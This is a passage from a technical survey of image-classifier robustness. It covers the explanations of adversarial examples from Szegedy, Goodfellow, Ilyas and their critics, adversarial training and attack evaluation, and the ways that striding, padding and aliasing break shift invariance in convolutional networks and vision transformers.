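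For the last row, the training program drew ten random alterations of each image, ran the network on all of them, and trained only on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower. Engstrom and colleagues used this rough search instead of finding the true worst case because following the gradient, which works well for pixel perturbations, often gets stuck when the search is over shifts and angles. It still raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a majority vote over the network's predictions on several random alterations of each test image raised worst-case accuracy to 56%.

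Almost all of that gain, however, was in handling rotation. For shifts alone, the worst-of-ten network scored 61.2% and the standard network 60.4%, both about 15 points below their scores on unaltered images. None of the training methods in the table eliminated that drop.

Training against pixel perturbations gave almost no protection against combined shifts and rotations, and it did not help against shifts alone. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8% to 34.1%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined a pixel attack with a shift and rotation, the accuracy losses roughly added up, as expected if the two weaknesses are largely separate.

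### What vision transformers added to the argument

The most influential evidence for the data view came from the 2020 vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which has little built-in spatial structure. Vision transformers could beat convolutional networks when both were trained on very large collections, such as the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k or a set of 300 million loosely labelled images. Gunasekar recounts that later work reached competitive accuracy with much less data than had first seemed necessary by using heavier augmentation, which could make up for having about a tenth as many images.

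The argument has since spread beyond photographs. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, cite recent systems for predicting molecular structure in which networks without built-in symmetry, trained on many transformed inputs, outperformed networks with it using the same amount of computation. These results are only indirect evidence about image recognition. In the paper's own tests, which included image recognition, augmentation usually made networks respond more consistently to transformed inputs but did not guarantee it.

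### Equal accuracy, unequal stability

A vision transformer that matches a convolutional network's accuracy may still be less stable, because accuracy is an average over images. Suppose a network labels 70% of images correctly at each of two positions. It may fail on the same 30% both times and never change a label, or it may fail on a different 30% each time and change its label for 60% of the images. Higher accuracy lowers this maximum, and a network with 96% accuracy at both positions can change its label for at most 8% of images. But even the flat accuracy of Gunasekar's best networks doesn't show that each image kept its label.

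In her third row of results, for example, the full recipe without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy on centred images from 77.6% to 95.1% but hardly improved its tolerance to shifts.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, give a cleaner comparison. They modified XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers, so that when the image shifts, the layers' outputs shift with it almost exactly. They trained both versions on ImageNet and then shifted the test images, wrapping content that left one side around to the other.

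| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a random shift | Correct at every shift of up to 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, smaller | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| XCiT, smaller, modified | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| XCiT, larger | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| XCiT, larger, modified | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |

The first two networks are about equally accurate, but one changes its predicted label after roughly one in six random shifts and the other after fewer than one in a hundred.

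It is harder to say whether transformers are generally less stable than convolutional networks. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined hundreds of trained networks and found that vision transformers were often more stable under shifts than convolutional ones. Michaeli and Soudry found that a plain vision transformer was less stable than any other transformer they tested when they moved the crop window by whole pixels. The results probably differ because the shifts were different sizes. The Lie derivative measures the response to extremely small movements. When Michaeli and Soudry tested shifts of a fraction of a pixel, the plain vision transformer did better than the unmodified XCiT and two other hybrids.

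Building stability into the architecture lengthens training. The larger modified XCiT took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original, mostly because of the extra filtering. Random crops, by contrast, add almost no training time.

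## The case that adversarial errors come from what networks learn

Shared filters and shifted training images deal with movement, but not with small changes to pixel values. The learned-features view attributes the errors these changes cause to the patterns a network uses to tell classes apart. This view grew out of the puzzle of why one perturbation, in the first adversarial examples, could cause errors in several separately trained networks.

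### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a label of their choice. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they wanted the perturbation *r* with the smallest L2 size for which *F*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum of two terms instead:

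*c* × |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the second is large when the network gives *l* a low probability. The researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to adjust the pixel values and lower the sum. They varied *c* to find a small perturbation that still produced the label.

The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise was far less effective. Handwritten digits with noise of standard deviation 1 were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations found by search, with a distortion of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

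If each network had its own random defects, caused by its starting weights and training images, a perturbation computed for one network should have little effect on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Then they perturbed test digits to fool A and tested B and C on them.

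| Change to the test digits | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The perturbation had little effect on C at its original size, but the enlarged version made C misclassify 43% of the digits, even though A and C shared no training images. Some of the perturbation's effect must therefore come from the digits themselves or from the way such networks learn, rather than from accidents in A's training. Because perturbations can transfer, an attacker who can't obtain a network's weights can train a substitute and use it to find perturbations that may fool the original. The transfer tests covered only small classifiers without convolutional layers.

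Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for its eight main layers multiply to about 790,000. That is too large to rule out adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that they exist. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples may occur because adversarial images are extremely rare but close to every ordinary image, much as rational numbers are rare among the real numbers but close to every one of them.

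### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't need rare pockets of bad images. In a single unit with weights *w*, a perturbation *η* changes the weighted sum of the inputs by *w* · *η*. If no input may change by more than ε, an attacker raises the sum most by increasing every input with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change then adds to the sum, which rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

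For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528. With ε = 1/255 and *m* = 0.01, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, although each value contributes only 0.00004. If the signs of the changes were random and every weight had size 0.01, the sum would typically move by about 0.015, which is 388 times less. The same weights on a 28-by-28 digit, with 784 inputs, would give an attacker only 0.03. (This comparison keeps the average weight fixed. Designers usually give units with more inputs smaller starting weights, so the effect grows more slowly in practice.)

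Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks by treating the loss *J* as linear near the image and setting the perturbation *η* = ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*), where ∇ₓ*J* lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. This *fast gradient sign method* needs only one gradient computation. For a linear classifier, it finds the exact worst case. On one trained to tell 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks are close to linear. Designers had built the networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

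As a digit moved further along this direction, the scores for the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. The adversarial images therefore filled broad regions, which doesn't fit the comparison with rational numbers.

The linear account explains how imperceptible changes add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit, and it only partly explains transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that different networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. When a deep network and a linear one both mislabelled a perturbed digit, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was instead compared with a network built from units that respond only near a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis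 doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. The networks it tested are made of many linear pieces, and if the assumption held exactly, an image and its perturbed copy would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the network bent more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This rules out the strict form of the linearity explanation. But a loss with many small bends can still rise steadily enough for a single gradient step to work, and the attack's success suggests that it often does.

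### Features that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the input directions in which networks are vulnerable carry real information about the label, so a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

In their framework, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal is. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

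- A feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, so that it points to the right class more than to the wrong one.
- It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each image.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose furriness scores 0.8 on the first test, a faint texture scores 0.3, and a permitted perturbation can lower either score by 0.5. Furriness drops to 0.3 and remains useful, but the texture drops to −0.2 and now indicates the wrong class. In ordinary training, the network learns to use both features because both reduce the loss on unaltered images.

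This account explains transfer more naturally than the linear account. If the texture is a property of the photographs, two networks trained on separate halves of a collection can both learn it, and a perturbation that reverses the texture will cause errors in both.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, using a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the two produced matching activations in the robust network's last hidden layer. A new network trained on these altered images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and considerably more robust than usual. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data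 contain the right features.

### Training on seemingly mislabelled images

The better-known experiment keeps only the non-robust features:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.
2. Assign each training image a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule (every cat becomes a dog, and so on).
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network from step 1 predict the new class.
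4. Store the perturbed image with the new class as its label. A person sees a photograph of a cat labelled "dog".
5. Train a fresh network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
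| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible content would label every cat in the test set a dog and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

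Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. Perturbations computed for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images, as one would expect if shared non-robust features cause transfer.

### The published objections

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the same six researchers who did the original work, answered each one in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

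Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label result. Random labels make furriness useless at first, since half of the furry animals might be labelled "cat" and half "dog". But if each perturbation makes an image slightly furrier whenever the new label is "cat", furriness becomes faintly predictive again, and a network could learn from that robust feature. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features of the random-label images that had been shown to be robust, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compared this with a total of 88%, but that is the original table's figure for Restricted ImageNet, and its CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. On the fixed-rule images the same classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, so Goh found no leakage there and considered that result sound. The original team replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to exclude such leakage.

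Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images have not been perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had got wrong. A new network trained on only these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network contain information about that network, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this. In a variant of the experiment, a network trained only on pictures of clothing, labelled as digits by a digit classifier, recognised 91% of real digits.

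The original team accepted that one network passes its features to the next in this way, but pointed out that the features must work on ordinary images, or the second network would score badly. This is reasonable, but Wallace's result still means that a network's success in learning from wrong labels isn't enough to show that the perturbations carry useful features. Showing this also requires perturbations that fool the first network but from which the second learns nothing.

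Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images meant to fool one network but not others. The usual search changes an image so that the attacked network predicts the target class. Nakkiran's search also aimed to keep ten other networks predicting the correct class. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images.

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on them |
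|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, usual search | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's search | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| L2, usual search | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| L2, Nakkiran's search | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they did not transfer to other networks, and a network could not learn to classify normal images from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit defects specific to one network, which he calls bugs.

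He also constructed a task in which, he argues, the data contain no fragile features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after a convolutional network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

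The original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they did state this in a footnote to their paper. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations support the link between features and transfer, since the ones without useful features did not transfer. Both points hold, but the remaining claim is narrower than the one in the paper's title: the usual attacks exploit useful features to a large extent, so fixing the bugs would not make networks robust.

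How strongly networks prefer these features is less clear. The original team reported that networks trained on the fixed-rule images relied more on the hidden features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication found the same for L2 perturbations, but for L-infinity perturbations the network agreed with the visible content more often (40.4%) than with the hidden features (23.7%).

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature to be empty, because one can invent such a feature for any dataset. Ilyas and colleagues concede part of this, since their definition would, for instance, count a robust feature mixed with useless noise as a useful non-robust one. But they answer that the fixed-rule experiment would fail if networks used only such mixtures, so their evidence is stronger than their definition.

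Later work has questioned how generally useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they still help when networks learn from images without labels. According to a summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), they are shortcuts that are useful only when a network trains on labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are less strange than they look, because they respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

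### Small distances that matter to the classifier

Ilyas and colleagues also make their argument geometrically, using two classes of points that each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The classes have opposite centres, *μ* and −*μ*, and the same spread, Σ. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the class averages divided by the coordinate's variance, so a coordinate with a small but very consistent difference gets a large weight.

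In an example with two coordinates, the class centres are at +1 and −1 in the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and at +0.1 and −0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. A typical point of the positive class, (1, 0.1), gets a score of 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering its second coordinate by only 0.2, to −0.1, changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3 and reverses the label.

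| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered points | Accuracy under the worst L2 change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both coordinates | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The second coordinate is a useful non-robust feature. It makes the classifier more accurate but also easy to attack, because the attacker measures distance in ordinary units, whereas the classifier measures it relative to the spread of the data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the extra loss an attacker can cause is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the two measures then agree. They also prove that robust training finds the correct class centres but overestimates the variance in the narrow directions, which lowers the weight on coordinates such as the second.

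The proofs assume two Gaussian classes with equal spread, a linear decision rule, an L2 attacker and, in effect, unlimited data. Photographs don't satisfy these conditions. The proofs also don't show that robustness always reduces accuracy. The paper describes a similar problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate without being robust.

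### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has examined *superposition* as a possible cause of adversarial errors. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Suppose one feature overlaps with each of 100 others by 0.05. In an ordinary image, nearly all of the others are inactive, and the overlap does no harm. An attacker who activates each of them by just 0.1 raises the reading for the first feature by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

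Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them in superposition and, apart from a dip at one arrangement, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In the networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one.

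For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence. The sparse autoencoders they trained, which are auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity down into separate features, worked better on more robust versions of the network. Nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so the causal test exists only for artificial ones. Gorton and Lewis therefore claim that superposition is at least one cause and say it may be the main one.

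Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. They then ran an ordinary gradient attack and compared its direction with the derived one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The gradient attacks scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and random perturbations scored 0. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more alike. Attacks on small vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer also showed the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

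The two accounts are largely compatible, but they differ about the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it contains patterns that predict the target class in ordinary photographs. In the superposition account, it may instead activate many unrelated features that share directions with the target. Gorton and Lewis argue that a network could still learn from seemingly mislabelled images in that case, because the unrelated features are useful too, but none of their experiments tests this explanation.

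Other recent papers mostly refine the earlier dispute. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws a distinction similar to Nakkiran's, separating perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the feature account to medical images. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test images that robust networks classify better than standard networks do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. If that is right, relying on these features can cause errors even without an attack.

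### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces the average loss on the training images with the average of the worst loss within the limit:

minimise over the weights θ: average of [ maximum over permitted *δ* of *L*(θ; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The maximum is the inner problem, in which an attacker picks the perturbation *δ*. The minimum is the outer problem, in which training picks the weights. For a single linear unit the inner problem has an exact answer, since the worst perturbation moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That is the 5.9 from the earlier example, so adversarial training pushes such a unit towards smaller weights. For a deep network, the training program has to search, usually by *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

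1. Start from the training image or a random point close to it.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Nakkiran, for example, used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.

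The outer update is then an ordinary training step. The program keeps the perturbed images fixed, calculates how the loss on them changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It then discards the perturbations because the updated network has different weak points. With ten inner steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

The version of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced altered images with a single gradient-sign step and took half of the loss from unaltered images. It reduced the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

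According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training works because its inner search finds input changes that make non-robust features misleading, so using those features raises the loss. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models drop such features, and gives two possible reasons: every feature that an attacker can flip adds to the loss, and non-robust features overlap more with the others. Dropping them removes information that helps on unaltered images, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy on those images that usually comes with adversarial training.

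### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave the measurement far too high. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a harmful perturbation exists for 50 of those 80. Its true robust accuracy is 30%. If an attack finds only 20 of the 50 perturbations, the measured robust accuracy is 60%.

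A single gradient step misses some perturbations that cause errors when the loss curves within the limit. The 17.9% error above comes from the same one-step attack that the network trained on, so it probably underestimates the worst-case error. Taking more steps and restarting from different random points helps find the perturbations that a single step misses. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and five restarts.

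Extra steps don't help if the gradient is uninformative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to pure black or pure white before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. But a tiny increase can still flip a pixel just below the threshold, and an attacker could find such pixels by trial and error or with a substitute network. Gorton and Lewis had a mild form of this problem because inactive units in their artificial networks have zero gradient, so they added a little noise before computing the attack.

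The RobustBench leaderboard uses a package called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. The attacks and their settings are the same for every defence, so designers no longer choose how to test their own. Three of the attacks follow gradients. The fourth makes random changes and uses only the network's output, so flat gradients don't stop it.

Thorough testing is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor to test a single large transformer with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. They emphasise that robust accuracy depends on the attack, the type of limit and the settings, so figures are comparable only when all of these match. The choice of images also affects the results. For some comparisons, they kept only images that every network classified correctly, which makes clean accuracy 100% by construction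 and robust accuracy higher than it would be on a full test set.

They propose a check that takes less computation and runs no attack. It compares the places where a network is most sensitive to pixel changes with the places where the image has edges, on the hypothesis that robust networks respond to visible structure. Depending on the version, the check ranked 83% to 85% of pairs of networks in the same order as the attacks did.

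## Why convolutional networks still change their answer after a one-pixel shift

The proof that convolution and global pooling give exact shift invariance fails if any layer skips positions, and most modern convolutional networks have several such layers. Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the predicted label in these networks, and explained the changes with a theorem from signal processing.

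### The one-pixel measurements

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks. VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the Keras software library, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. For each network they took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- *Crop*: cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size, then do the same with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
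- *Black background*: shrink the photograph, place it at a random position on a black square, then move it by one pixel.
- *Filled background*: do the same, but fill the black area with averages of nearby pixels.
- *Resizing*: leave the photograph where it is on the black square and enlarge it by one pixel.

Cropping produces natural-looking images, but it removes a thin strip of the scene at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge. Placing the photograph on a black background keeps all of it in both images, but the result looks unlike most training images. The table gives the share of pairs in which the top label changed.

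| Network | Library | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

The often-quoted figure of 30% is therefore the top of the range, and about 6% is more typical for ordinary crops. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same basic design, but one changed its label on crops more than twice as often as the other, so the failure rate also depends on the trained weights.

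When two classes are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can change the label. To check for this, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. In the PyTorch networks, it changed by an average of about 4 percentage points for crops and 6 to 9 points on a black background. These averages include the many images that kept their label, so near-ties can't explain all the failures.

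### What a stride throws away

A layer with a stride of 2 reduces the row (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0) to (1,1,1,1). If the row shifts by one place, the same layer produces (0,0,0,0). These are the same outputs that a uniformly bright row and a uniformly dark row would give. This distortion, called *aliasing*, occurs when a signal contains more detail than the samples can represent. The Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem sets the limit at two samples per cycle of the fastest variation. The finest pattern that a stride of 2 preserves therefore repeats every four positions, but this row repeats every two.

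Feature maps can contain detail too fine for a stride of 2 to sample reliably. Suppose a filter responds to an ear only when the ear is exactly in the centre of its window. The feature map then has a single nonzero value, which a stride of 2 keeps if the ear is at an even position and drops if it is at an odd one. If the filter also responds when the ear is slightly off centre, the stride keeps part of the response at either position.

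Azulay and Weiss call a feature map *shiftable* if the values at the sampled positions *x*ᵢ determine all the others by interpolation:

*r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *r*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *B* is a fixed curve that sets how much each sample contributes to the positions around it. Summing both sides over all positions gives Σₓ *r*(*x*) = *K* Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ), where the constant *K* is the sum of *B*. The left side is the sum over the full map, which stays the same when the image moves, so the sum over the samples must stay the same too. Stride is therefore compatible with exact invariance if the map has no detail finer than the sampling theorem allows.

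Ordinary networks don't enforce this condition. Without it, the architecture guarantees the same output only when the image shifts by a whole number of sampling steps, and the size of a step is the product of the layers' strides. InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60, so the guarantee covers only shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 shifts. The network may well give the same label after other shifts, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

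Zhang found that the feature maps in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 moved exactly with the image until the first pooling layer subsampled them. After five pooling layers, an exact match is guaranteed only for shifts in multiples of 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image.

Sensitivity to small shifts builds up with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of ImageNet networks and repeated the crop test. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for classifiers that used early layers, and more often for those that used deeper ones.

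### How the border reveals position

Even a network without stride can treat positions differently, because convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros so that filters can be applied at the edges. Take a row of five identical pixels, (1,1,1,1,1), and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours. With a zero at each end, the result is (2,3,3,3,2). A second identical layer gives (5,8,9,8,5). Each value now depends on its distance from the border, even though the original pixels were identical, and this effect spreads one place further inward with every layer. If the row wrapped round instead, the values would be equal at every position.

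Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that commonly used networks encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) identified zero padding as the cause, since networks without padding did not encode position. The position information helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

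*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that position information survives global pooling, even though pooling averages over each whole feature map. It survives because networks encode position in separate channels (feature maps). For example, one map might respond to ears near the left border and another to ears near the right. Averaging discards the position within each map, but comparing the two averages still shows which side the ear was on.

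### The dense layers at the end

When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced the dense final layers of VGG-16 with global averages, some sensitivity to shifts remained. They traced part of it to the pooling layers, using a small network that classified handwritten digits. Its accuracy peaked whenever the digit's shift was a multiple of the pooling size, so a pooling size of 3 produced peaks every three pixels. In a larger network with global averages from several depths, faint bands of lower accuracy persisted at higher image resolutions.

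Removing the dense layers saves memory. In the experiments by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, the dense version has 20.0 million parameters and the smallest pooled version has 14.8 million, a reduction of about a quarter. Their headline figure is a reduction of about 90%, from 138 million parameters to 14 million, but the 138 million is for the standard VGG-16, not the dense version they tested.

The change also improved LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two images look to people. LPIPS compares the images' activations in a network such as VGG-16, so it can score a harmless shift as serious damage. With pooled features, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.75 to 0.89 on a collection of distorted images that the researchers had not used for training, but fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on the collection they had used. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that structural changes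 are better than data augmentation alone, but their main classification experiments compare final stages, not training methods, so they provide little support for this.

### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early convolutional networks did this to some extent with average pooling, but designers later preferred max pooling because it gave better results. Zhang split max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then dropping every second value, and added a blur between them.

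For his example row, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, this version works as follows:

1. Take the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Blur with the weights 1, 2, 1 divided by 4, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.
3. Keep every second value. Depending on the shift, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

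The two results still differ, but by much less than without the blur. Both now add up to 3, whereas the unblurred results add up to 2 and 4. The same method works for a convolution with a stride of 2. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the nonlinear function, blurs the result and only then drops values.

Zhang tested filters of different lengths in a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with and without shifted training images. The table gives shift consistency and accuracy on randomly shifted test images.

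| Blur filter | Consistency, no shifts in training | Accuracy, no shifts in training | Consistency, shifts in training | Accuracy, shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 87.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| 3 values | 93.9% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 values | 96.3% | 92.6% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| 7 values | 98.1% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 93.2% |

The longest blur filter made the network more consistent than training on shifted images did, and using both made it the most consistent. Blurring raised accuracy by 5.6 points in a network trained without shifted images but lowered it by 0.6 points in one trained with them.

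On ImageNet the gains were smaller. Blurring made ResNet50 between 0.8 and 2.1 points more consistent, depending on the filter, and 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate. Doubling the number of layers takes much more computation than blurring but raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring also lowered the error on images with noise, fog and other damage from 60.6% to 58.1%.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on photographs placed on a background at an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They explain why by blurring two seven-value signals, one shifted by one place from the other, with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

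| Step | First signal | Its sum | Shifted signal | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blur | (0,0,0,1,0,0,0) | 1 | (0,0,1,0,0,0,0) | 1 |
| After the blur | (0,1,4,6,4,1,0) | 16 | (1,4,6,4,1,0,0) | 16 |
| Every second value | (0,4,4,0) | 8 | (1,6,1,0) | 8 |
| Only values above 5 | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | (0,6,0,0) | 6 |

Up to the third row, blurring makes the sum the same whichever positions the layer keeps. The filter's first, third and fifth weights add up to 8, and so do its second and fourth, so the bright pixel contributes 8 to the sum in either case.

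The last row applies a ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, which replaces negative values with 0. With a bias of −5, it responds only to values above 5, so the two 4s become 0 while the 6 remains. (A standard ReLU would output 6 − 5 = 1, but the paper's table keeps the full 6. The sums differ either way.) A linear network would have stayed invariant, but the threshold makes the total depend on how the response is spread.

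A better filter doesn't solve this problem. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) describes a downsampling method that keeps only the low frequencies, and proves that this step itself is shift-equivariant, which Zhang's filters achieve only approximately. But as Chaman and Dokmanić point out, even an ideal filter leaves two different sets of samples, and a later ReLU can treat them differently. Zhang's ImageNet networks may have another weakness, because he left the first strided convolution in most of them unblurred to avoid the extra computation of running it at full resolution.

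### Choosing which positions to keep

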